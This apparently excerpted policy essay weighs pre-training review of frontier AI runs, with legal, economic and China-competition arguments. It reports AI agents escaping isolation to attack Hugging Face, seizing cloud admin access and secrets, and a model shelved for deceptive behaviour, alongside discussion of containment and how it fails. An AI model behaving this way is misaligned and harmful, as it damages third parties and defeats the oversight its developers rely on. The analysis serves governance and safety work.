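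Developers could reply that they can delete the weights or lock them away. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the known damage from that summer could also be repaired, since companies can replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers. A training run does permanent harm only if it ends in the loss of the model or an attack by it.

That reply is correct, but deletion helps only if nobody has made a copy, and a company may not know whether anyone has. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the worst of it and four days after Hugging Face announced a breach. By then, some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset, where anyone could have downloaded it.

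The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios reports that they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. A model that escapes its isolation could weaken the security that protects the developer's other models, so a developer can't treat theft and misbehaviour as separate risks.

The theft calculation also gives a reason to doubt the need for early review. If better security cut the weekly chance of theft from 1% to 0.1%, the chance over a year would fall from 41% to about 5%. The quality of security therefore matters far more than whether officials check it two weeks before the run starts or one week after. A thief who broke in during the first few days would find only a barely trained model, so a regulator that inspected every new run promptly could prevent much of the loss without delaying any of them.

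Inspecting before the run starts still has an advantage if a thief can keep a way in. Someone who entered Halden's checkpoint store on the second day might leave hidden access and return in the eighth week for the finished base model. Halden would then have to find the intruder as well as lock out its contractors. Checking the store beforehand is also easy, because the list of people with access exists before the run starts.

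### Pressure to use a finished model

The claim about pressure doesn't require anyone to be irrational. Let V be what a model is worth to its developer, K the cost of training it, and R the accident costs that the developer expects to bear. Before training, the run makes sense if

V > K + R.

Once the model exists, the developer can't recover K, so using the model makes sense if

V > R.

Suppose K is the $247 million that Halden spends on computing, V is $400 million and R is $200 million. If Halden knew R in advance, it would not train the model, because K and R total $447 million, which is more than V. If it learnt R only after training, it would use the model, because K would already be spent and V is more than R. An official who counted costs in the same way would also permit some finished models whose training should have been refused. Harm to the public that the developer doesn't pay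 for makes the problem worse at both stages.

The clearest evidence against this step is that OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No regulator forced the decision, and OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic at the time. A developer doesn't always release a finished model, even when it has strong commercial reasons to do so.

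Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will reuse the base model in later versions of GPT-6, so the company lost mainly the work done after pre-training and some time. GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The timing is consistent with commercial pressure but doesn't prove it, because the new version may simply have been good enough to release.

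OpenAI has also abandoned a model during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company won't resume training the model involved in the September incident. That was a research model, so OpenAI probably lost little revenue. It would be harder to abandon an expensive base model with a fault that more post-training couldn't repair, and OpenAI hasn't reported facing that situation.

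Pressure to approve a run also builds before training starts. By the time a developer is ready to begin, it has reserved chips, hired staff and spent far more on research than the final run will cost. A refusal at that point saves K but still disappoints investors and leaves a gap in the product schedule. Officials would face less pressure than after training, but still a significant amount. To decide before anyone had much at stake, they would have to review the run when the company was ordering its chips, and it might not have a plan to review by then.

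The step is therefore plausible, and the arithmetic behind it is sound, but the evidence from 2026 is thin and points both ways.

### Whether later controls would be enough

The fourth step is the most important because it compares a training review with the alternatives. A state could instead require developers to pass its main check before release or before internal use. It could also require no such check and enforce a containment standard, with rules for isolation, monitoring and the security of weights whenever a company trained or tested a powerful model.

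| Control | What it could prevent | A recent case that it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before training | Runs with poor security, or with tools the developer can't contain | The run of 20 September, if officials had required an attack on the isolation | Officials can't foresee much of the model's behaviour or check tests that don't exist yet |
| Containment standard | Theft, and attacks by agents in training and tests | The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches | A company may wrongly believe that it complies |
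| Approval before internal use | Misuse by staff, and sabotage of the company's research | The failures in OpenAI's model for long tasks, if approval began with a small trial | It comes after training and after the riskiest tests |
| Release testing | Harm to or by customers | GPT-6.1 Astra | It never applies to a model the company keeps for itself |

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that release tests can work. They found faults in the finished model while the company could still hold it back, and customers had a replacement within weeks. No forecast made before training could have been so specific. But Jain said that OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies that other models may face a lower one. The model behind the Hugging Face attack would never have reached a release test, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

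Requiring approval before internal use would cover models that never go on sale and give officials a working system to examine. It would also fill a gap in OpenAI's governance framework, which covers internal use only for the risk that a model gets around oversight and leaves out misuse by employees. The public usually learns about internal use late, if at all. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate chapter on internal deployment, but OpenAI published it on the day it released the model.

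Approval at this point would require evidence from tests, but the worst incidents happened during tests. Hugging Face was breached while OpenAI was measuring what its models could do. The British AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests, so moving tests to a government laboratory doesn't remove the danger. A law could count dangerous tests as internal use and require approval for them in advance, but officials would then be deciding without the test results. They would have to judge instead whether the test environment was secure enough to contain the model.

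OpenAI's experience with its model for long tasks is also a reason not to rely too heavily on advance approval. OpenAI found new kinds of failure only when staff used the model, which it says reinforced the value of iterative deployment, meaning gradual use that teaches the developer what to fix. If nobody may use a model until officials know how it fails, some of its failures will go undiscovered. This argument is good for mistakes that staff can catch and reverse, but much weaker for a break-in at another company. Even OpenAI began with limited access and paused it when problems appeared. An approval system could do the same by first permitting a small, closely monitored trial.

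**A containment standard** is the most serious alternative to a gate before training, because it would apply from the first step of a run to the last test and no company would have to wait. It also covers things that officials can check. OpenAI adopted part of such a standard in October 2026, when it cut off internet access for its models in training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". If every developer had followed that rule, with all tests monitored, most of the incidents described here would have been much less likely.

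Supporters of a gate can reply that OpenAI already believed it was containing its models. It had tested the isolation that failed in July, and its safety case for the September run relied on a restriction that also failed. A company can break a containment standard without knowing it, and a fine afterwards would do little to help Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that a lot can happen before a company knows the extent of it.

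That reply establishes that someone other than the developer should test the containment, but this doesn't require a licence. Officials could require an outside team to try to break out of Halden's isolation before reinforcement learning starts, and forbid the start only if the team succeeds. They would still need to estimate how good the model will be at hacking, because it might escape isolation that the outside team could not, and forecasts of hacking ability have often been too low. They could allow for this by repeating the test during training, with Halden's latest checkpoint as one of the attackers.

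A containment standard is also inadequate if a planned model may be too capable for any available isolation. The only protection then is not to train it. METR touches on this when it says that companies should avoid developing models their safeguards can't safely handle. Nobody has shown that any training run so far was in this category, but the possibility is the main reason to let a regulator refuse a run as well as require changes to it.

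### Before training or during it

Even if the first four steps are right, it may not follow that officials need power over training. METR's paper accepts most of those steps but doesn't call for licensing. It recommends earlier tests, better forecasts, stronger security and more openness, all of which companies could do themselves. At a minimum, it recommends that they test a model for dangerous abilities before using it widely in-house.

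The events of 2026 make it harder to justify leaving these measures to the companies. OpenAI had monitoring, a security team and written safeguards, but its staff let the June evaluation continue after an alert, and its September run went on for hours after another. No one outside the company had the authority to stop either. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to provide some of that authority by barring OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, Engadget reports. His request combines the two policies, because OpenAI could not start a run until it had an overseer, but the overseer would do most of its work during the run.

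Whether a danger justifies delaying a training run depends on whether the harm would be permanent and whether officials would learn much by letting the run begin. For checkpoint theft, both considerations favor delay. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and the first weeks of training would give officials no new information about who can access the stored weights. The risk of theft therefore supports requiring approval before pre-training, but only a narrow requirement under which officials check whether the weights will be secure and let the run proceed if they will be.

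The danger that a model will take harmful actions during training supports a second gate, before reinforcement learning gives the model tools. Until then the model can only predict text, so delaying pre-training to prevent such actions would achieve little. By the start of reinforcement learning, officials can test the base model and the system that isolates it. These tests would still miss habits that develop later, as those of OpenAI's agents did between May and July, so regulators also need monitoring, incident reports and the power to stop the run while it is under way. Accidents during testing mostly call for containment rules and inspections at the time of the test.

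The risk of harm from a company's internal use of a model is a weak reason to require approval before training. Officials can learn far more about that risk from the working model, and they can limit what it has access to before staff rely on it. The case for acting at training assumes that later controls are too weak. This is true of release testing, which doesn't cover a model the company never sells. If companies needed approval before internal use and had to meet a containment standard checked by inspectors, the remaining gaps would mainly be theft and models too capable to contain.

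The growing pressure to use a finished model is the only premise that supports judging the whole project before the money is spent. It would justify refusing a run if officials could tell in advance that the finished model would be unacceptable. They could seldom tell this from current forecasts, so for most runs the premise supports only putting the developer's stop conditions in writing before training starts, while the developer still has little to lose by agreeing to them.

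## Objections from cost, foreign rivals, market concentration, political misuse and law

### Benefits that arrive later

Even a narrow review before training would delay some developers, and the public would get the benefits of their models later. If a new model can help doctors find a treatment, delaying the model delays that help. Daniel Castro makes this argument in his September 2026 statement on the Sanders–Casar bill. In ITIF's view, the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, so a ban would give up real gains to avoid predicted harms.

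A rough calculation can show when a delay is worth its price. Suppose Halden's finished model would be worth $20 million a day to the public, on top of what people already get from existing models. Releasing it 30 days later then costs the public $600 million. If the review lowers the probability of an accident by p, and the accident would do damage D, the delay is worthwhile when

p × D > $600 million.

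To justify a month's delay, a review has to lower the probability of a $50 billion accident by more than 1.2 percentage points. For a $1 billion accident, the level of damage at which the FRONTIER Act's stop power begins, it would have to lower the probability by more than 60 points, which hardly any review could do. Delaying every large run by a month therefore makes sense only if the dangers are much bigger than the incidents of 2026.

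The cost is lower if the review doesn't delay the release, for example if Halden files early enough for the standstill to end on the day it intended to start. The cost is much higher with an open-ended pause, which is what Castro was attacking. If the bill's pause lasted just over three years, as the first pause on pathogen research did, the same $20 million a day would add up to about $23 billion for this model alone.

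Investors seem to expect regulation to cost something. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterm elections. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) attributes the fall partly to fears that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly to doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off, so we can't tell how much of the loss investors blamed on regulation. Share prices also reflect companies' profits and leave out most of the benefit to everyone else.

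Castro's other argument about cost is that safety research should proceed alongside more capable systems. Researchers can't study a failure that no existing model shows, as OpenAI learned from its model for long tasks. If nobody could train better models than today's, safety researchers would eventually run out of new behaviour to study.

But they are a long way from that point. Anthropic learned how cheating can spread into other misbehaviour by deliberately retraining a model, and OpenAI tested new safeguards on smaller runs while its largest run was on hold. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to work like this. During a longer pause, a regulator could let one developer train a larger model for study in isolation, although someone could still steal the model, and its developer would want to sell it.

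### The lead over China

Probably the most influential objection in Washington is that American restraint would give China the lead. Castro argued that China won't stop just because the United States does, and that a Chinese lead would damage American security without removing the underlying risks. Some Democrats agree, including Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who said in March 2026 that a moratorium would let China move faster. Even Dario Amodei, who wants to slow down, accepts part of the argument. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have".

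Most estimates put the American lead over China at between four and nine months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests a smaller gap. It found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In hacking it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

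Bloomberg Intelligence seems to contradict this. Its analyst found in October 2026 that the gap on the LiveBench test had shrunk from 15% earlier in the year to 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But the two scores were 81.1 and 83.4 out of 100, and a difference in scores can't be converted into months. The gap also depends on the test. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The models also differ in hacking ability, which matters most for many of the proposed reviews. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a leading Chinese model from July performed significantly below the newest American ones.

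All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. American companies have held back some of their strongest systems, so their real lead may be longer, but nobody outside China knows what Chinese companies are holding back.

In the worked example, the first objection delayed Halden by 24 days, and a stop order brought the total delay to 47. If every generation of American models took 47 days longer and Chinese developers kept their pace, a seven-month American lead would last for four or five generations. With a 24-day delay it would last for about nine, and if developers filed early it might not shrink at all. A one-year pause would be longer than every recent estimate of the gap and all but the widest gap in Epoch AI's record.

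Chinese developers might also slow down, because some of their progress may come from American models. In September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models (training their own on the outputs) on a large scale, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation. To the extent that the accusation is true, slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy.

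The gap also limits what a review can achieve. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, and CAISI notes that anyone who runs such a model can get round its safeguards. If a review holds back an American model with a dangerous ability, and a Chinese company publishes weights with the same ability six months later, the review has delayed the danger by six months at most. Defenders could do a lot in that time, such as repairing the software flaws that the American model found.

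Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the problem is partly psychological. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She also finds many of the reasons for alarm weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but lacks the advanced chips to use that power for training. Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

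She is right that an objection with no stopping point could defeat any rule, however short the delay. But people who fear losing the race could reply that the uncertainty favours caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the gap was "narrow and fragile". Congress could answer both by setting a numerical limit in law, such as a maximum number of days a year that the average review may delay American developers.

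### Training abroad and export controls

American companies might also move their training abroad to avoid a national regulator that could delay it. Halden could rent 50,000 chips in another country, train a model there and bring the weights back.

Congress could close much of this gap by applying the duty to any developer based in the United States, wherever its chips are, and to any company that offers a covered model to American customers. A developer could still move its headquarters abroad, but it would have to persuade its researchers to move too, and it would need chips that the United States has some control over.

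Recent experience suggests that the United States has considerable influence over the use of chips abroad. Chinese companies have long rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on such rentals, that the region now has spare capacity, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. An American company that went abroad to avoid a review would face the same pressure.

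Export controls also help with the first worry, since they slow China while American developers wait. Tom's Hardware, a trade publication, projects that the gap could grow to nine months. Its chip comparison gives some support, since Huawei's upcoming processor would do about a twenty-fifth as many low-precision operations per second as Nvidia's newest. Bloomberg Intelligence draws the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's scores, because Chinese companies are learning to get more from the hardware they have. Both could be right over different periods, since the controls could hold China back for now while giving it a stronger reason to build its own chips.

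### International agreement

If all countries delayed training runs, none would lose ground to the others. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the problem behind the letter, which is that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its rivals, even if most would prefer a slower pace for everyone.

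Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, points out that the employees' open letter calls for preparations for later coordination and does not ask for a slowdown now, although it is sometimes read that way. Fortune (2026) describes the aim as a way to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees want the option of a pause, but it gives little reason to think they want a national training licence.

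The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted a treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that members complied. The drafters call many of their numbers guesses and expect that governments would split the contents among several agreements. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

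The comparison works for drafting an agreement but less well for inspections. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, but the methods for checking what a chip has computed are unfinished. A limit on training compute would also become less useful as developers learned to do more with less, so the parties would have to keep renegotiating it.

The United States and China have had much smaller aims in their actual talks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would meet by November. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected them to set up a way to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but not to reach a comprehensive agreement on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit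 might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

In November, the United States and China planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Neither government is known to have offered to limit training.

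In an Associated Press interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, Bernie Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The example shows that rivals can agree on limits and inspections. But the two leaders signed that treaty, which covered medium-range missiles, in 1987, six years after talks began, while Halden's pre-training takes eight weeks.

A national rule could still come first and make an international agreement easier. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents before they could notify each other. Similarly, a government that doesn't know which large training runs are under way at home can't credibly promise another country to limit them. This is a stronger argument for a duty to notify, which takes almost no time,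 than for a long unilateral pause.

### Large firms and the companies that want to join them

Licensing can protect the companies that already have a licence. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, made this argument against a Senate bill with licensing requirements for AI, saying that established developers might cope with the burden but start-ups would fare worse. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's blueprint. OpenAI promised not to burden start-ups, but she thinks the audits and evaluations would work as a "tollbooth" when a start-up tries to reach the frontier.

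The burden of filing costs depends on the threshold. Suppose a filing, including its safety case and outside tests, costs $5 million. That adds about 22% to the computing cost of a run that just reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4% for Halden's pre-training, and about 2% for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's plan both set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cost objection applies much more strongly to them than to a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

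Waiting for a regulator's decision is harder for a small company than for a large one. A large developer can use its idle chips for other work, but a start-up with one cluster and one planned model may have nothing else to run, and its investors' money may run out before the regulator replies. A fixed deadline for the regulator would help such a company more than a lower fee.

A high threshold, or a spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would exempt most small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems. Exempting everyone else could reduce concentration, since the leaders would have to wait while their followers caught up. But the exemption doesn't remove Khan's tollbooth, because a company that wants to challenge the leaders must eventually cross the same threshold. The regulator could lower the cost of review by charging fees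 in proportion to revenue and lending small developers its testing tools.

Large firms might also shape the standards. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its isolated systems. If the regulator made that the standard, a company without a frontier model would struggle to meet it. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it, because officials often learn what good practice is from the companies with the most experience of it. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is continuously open to influence from the most technically capable company.

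Her remedy is to consult the public and give reasons for each change, as American law normally requires for binding rules. A start-up could then object to a test that only OpenAI can run. However, the most thorough comments tend to come from companies with large legal departments, so consultation makes capture easier to see but doesn't rule it out.

### A government that wants to hurt a company

An official who can delay a training run could use a technical pretext to punish Halden if the president disliked its chief executive, or to help one of Halden's rivals if that rival supplied the army. Conservative critics of the Sanders–Casar bill have warned of a politicised agency, and people on the left could easily say the same of an agency under President Trump.

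Events in 2026 made political misuse more than a theoretical worry. Fortune reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. During those months, two Anthropic models were suspended under export law, after the administration had already banned the company from the Pentagon. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, since they may have had good security reasons, but outsiders had no published standard by which to judge them.

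That record also weakens the objection, because the government did all this without a training law, and refusing to pass one wouldn't take the power away. A statute that listed the only permitted grounds for a stop could leave officials with less room for favouritism than they have now, if its safeguards were strong enough.

| Safeguard | How it would protect Halden | How a hostile official could get round it | What it would cost |
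|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria | The office can object only on listed grounds, such as an insecure checkpoint store. | Rely on a ground that turns on a forecast | Officials can't act on a danger that nobody listed. |
| Published reasons | Anyone can compare Halden's treatment with its rivals'. | Keep the important part secret | Details may help thieves and competitors. |
| Court approval | A judge must agree before the delay begins. | Claim that national security requires the judge to defer | The government acts more slowly in an emergency. |

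Fixed criteria work best for faults that officials can check, such as who has access to checkpoints. They protect a company much less when the decision depends on how capable a future model will be, because an official can nearly always find an expert who expects the worst. Published reasons help most over time. If the office objected to Halden's contractors but cleared a rival with the same fault, Halden could prove the unequal treatment only if both decisions were on record.

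Court approval is the strongest protection for a company, but requiring it for every 30-day wait would be wasteful. A law could allow a short delay on an official's signature and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this for short delays, but it leaves longer orders to the Secretary of Commerce instead of a judge. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval from the start.

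The risk of political misuse also depends on what happens when the regulator doesn't respond. Under a training licence, a hostile official can hurt a company by leaving its application unread, and the delay looks like a shortage of staff. Under a standstill, the official has to object by a deadline and give a signed reason, or the run can go ahead. This makes a standstill safer against a spiteful regulator, but weaker against the mistakes of an understaffed one.

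Making the agency independent would give it only limited protection from political misuse. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss the single head of a consumer-finance agency. A Department of Artificial Intelligence under one secretary would therefore answer to the White House, even if its statute called for decisions based on scientific judgement.

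### Whether training is protected speech

No American court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the training of an AI model, but some related law is settled. Courts strongly disfavour prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused on this ground to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Federal appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, while letting the government regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

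From here on, lawyers can only argue by analogy. Halden could say that its choice of data and rewards is an editorial judgement, like a newspaper's choice of articles, and that a training licence is like a licence to run a printing press. The government could reply that training is an industrial process, and that the licence regulates theft and hacking, whatever opinions the model expresses. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate conduct that includes some expression if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing that expression and restricts no more expression than necessary.

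Under that test, rules about checkpoint security and network access should have a good chance of surviving. A refusal to approve a training run because the model might spread particular opinions should fail. A ban on training with virus genomes falls in between because it singles out data by content, but for a reason unrelated to anyone's views.

If a court did treat a review as censorship, the type of power the regulator used would matter. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film licences, requires a censor to decide within a short fixed time, go to court to enforce a refusal, and carry the burden of proof there. Halden's licence for reinforcement learning would fail, since Halden has to prove its case and the run cannot go ahead until the regulator answers. The 30-day standstill before pre-training would come closer to passing. The Supreme Court held in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*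 (2002) that permits unrelated to content don't need all these protections but do need definite standards.

### How much Congress can leave to a regulator

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test that dates from 1928. The Supreme Court has struck down federal laws for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both from 1935. It upheld a telephone-subsidy programme against such a challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), although three justices dissented and favoured stricter limits on delegation.

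A training law could therefore let the regulator update a compute threshold, as long as Congress explained what the threshold was for. A description such as "the level at which models may be able to cause mass casualties" would probably be enough. If the Sanders–Casar bill let the secretary redefine "advanced" AI without any such guidance, it would invite a challenge, and judges would examine the delegation more carefully because the bill carries prison sentences. But in *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court let the attorney general temporarily ban drugs, even though selling them would then carry criminal penalties.

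Agencies now have less freedom to apply old laws to new purposes. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An administration that tried to use the Defense Production Act to license training runs would have to contend with both rulings. A new law should therefore state plainly whether the regulator may refuse a run, delay it or only ask about it. Accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill disagree about which of these powers it would grant.

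### What a delay owes the developer

The Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what process is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much more procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest. A rule that makes every developer wait 30 days doesn't require individual hearings, because the Supreme Court has held since 1915 that general rules don't require them. That holding doesn't cover an objection to one company's plan or a stop order, because each is a decision about a particular company.

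In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. The Court upheld immediate closures of dangerous surface mines in 1981. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed regulators to suspend a bank official even though a decision might take 90 days. But it ruled for a suspended horse trainer in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), because New York's law didn't guarantee him a prompt hearing. The FRONTIER Act's deadlines, which include a decision within 30 days, look safe by comparison. Halden could still argue that 30 days matter more in a market where models go out of date in months.

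It is less clear what the government owes a developer whose first application it refuses. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), due process protects a benefit only if the person has a legitimate claim to it, not just a hope of receiving it. If the statute tells the regulator to approve any plan that meets the criteria, the developer has a fairly strong claim. If it says only that the regulator may approve the plan, the government will argue that the developer had no claim to approval. The developer would answer that it already had the right to use its own computers.

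Developers might also demand compensation for the delay, arguing that the government had taken their property. *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), a case about land around Lake Tahoe, makes such a claim difficult. The Supreme Court held that building moratoria totalling 32 months were not automatically a taking and that such claims depend on the facts. It added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special scepticism. The government would probably owe Halden nothing for a month's review, but Halden could have a case if the pause lasted until a new department was fully staffed.
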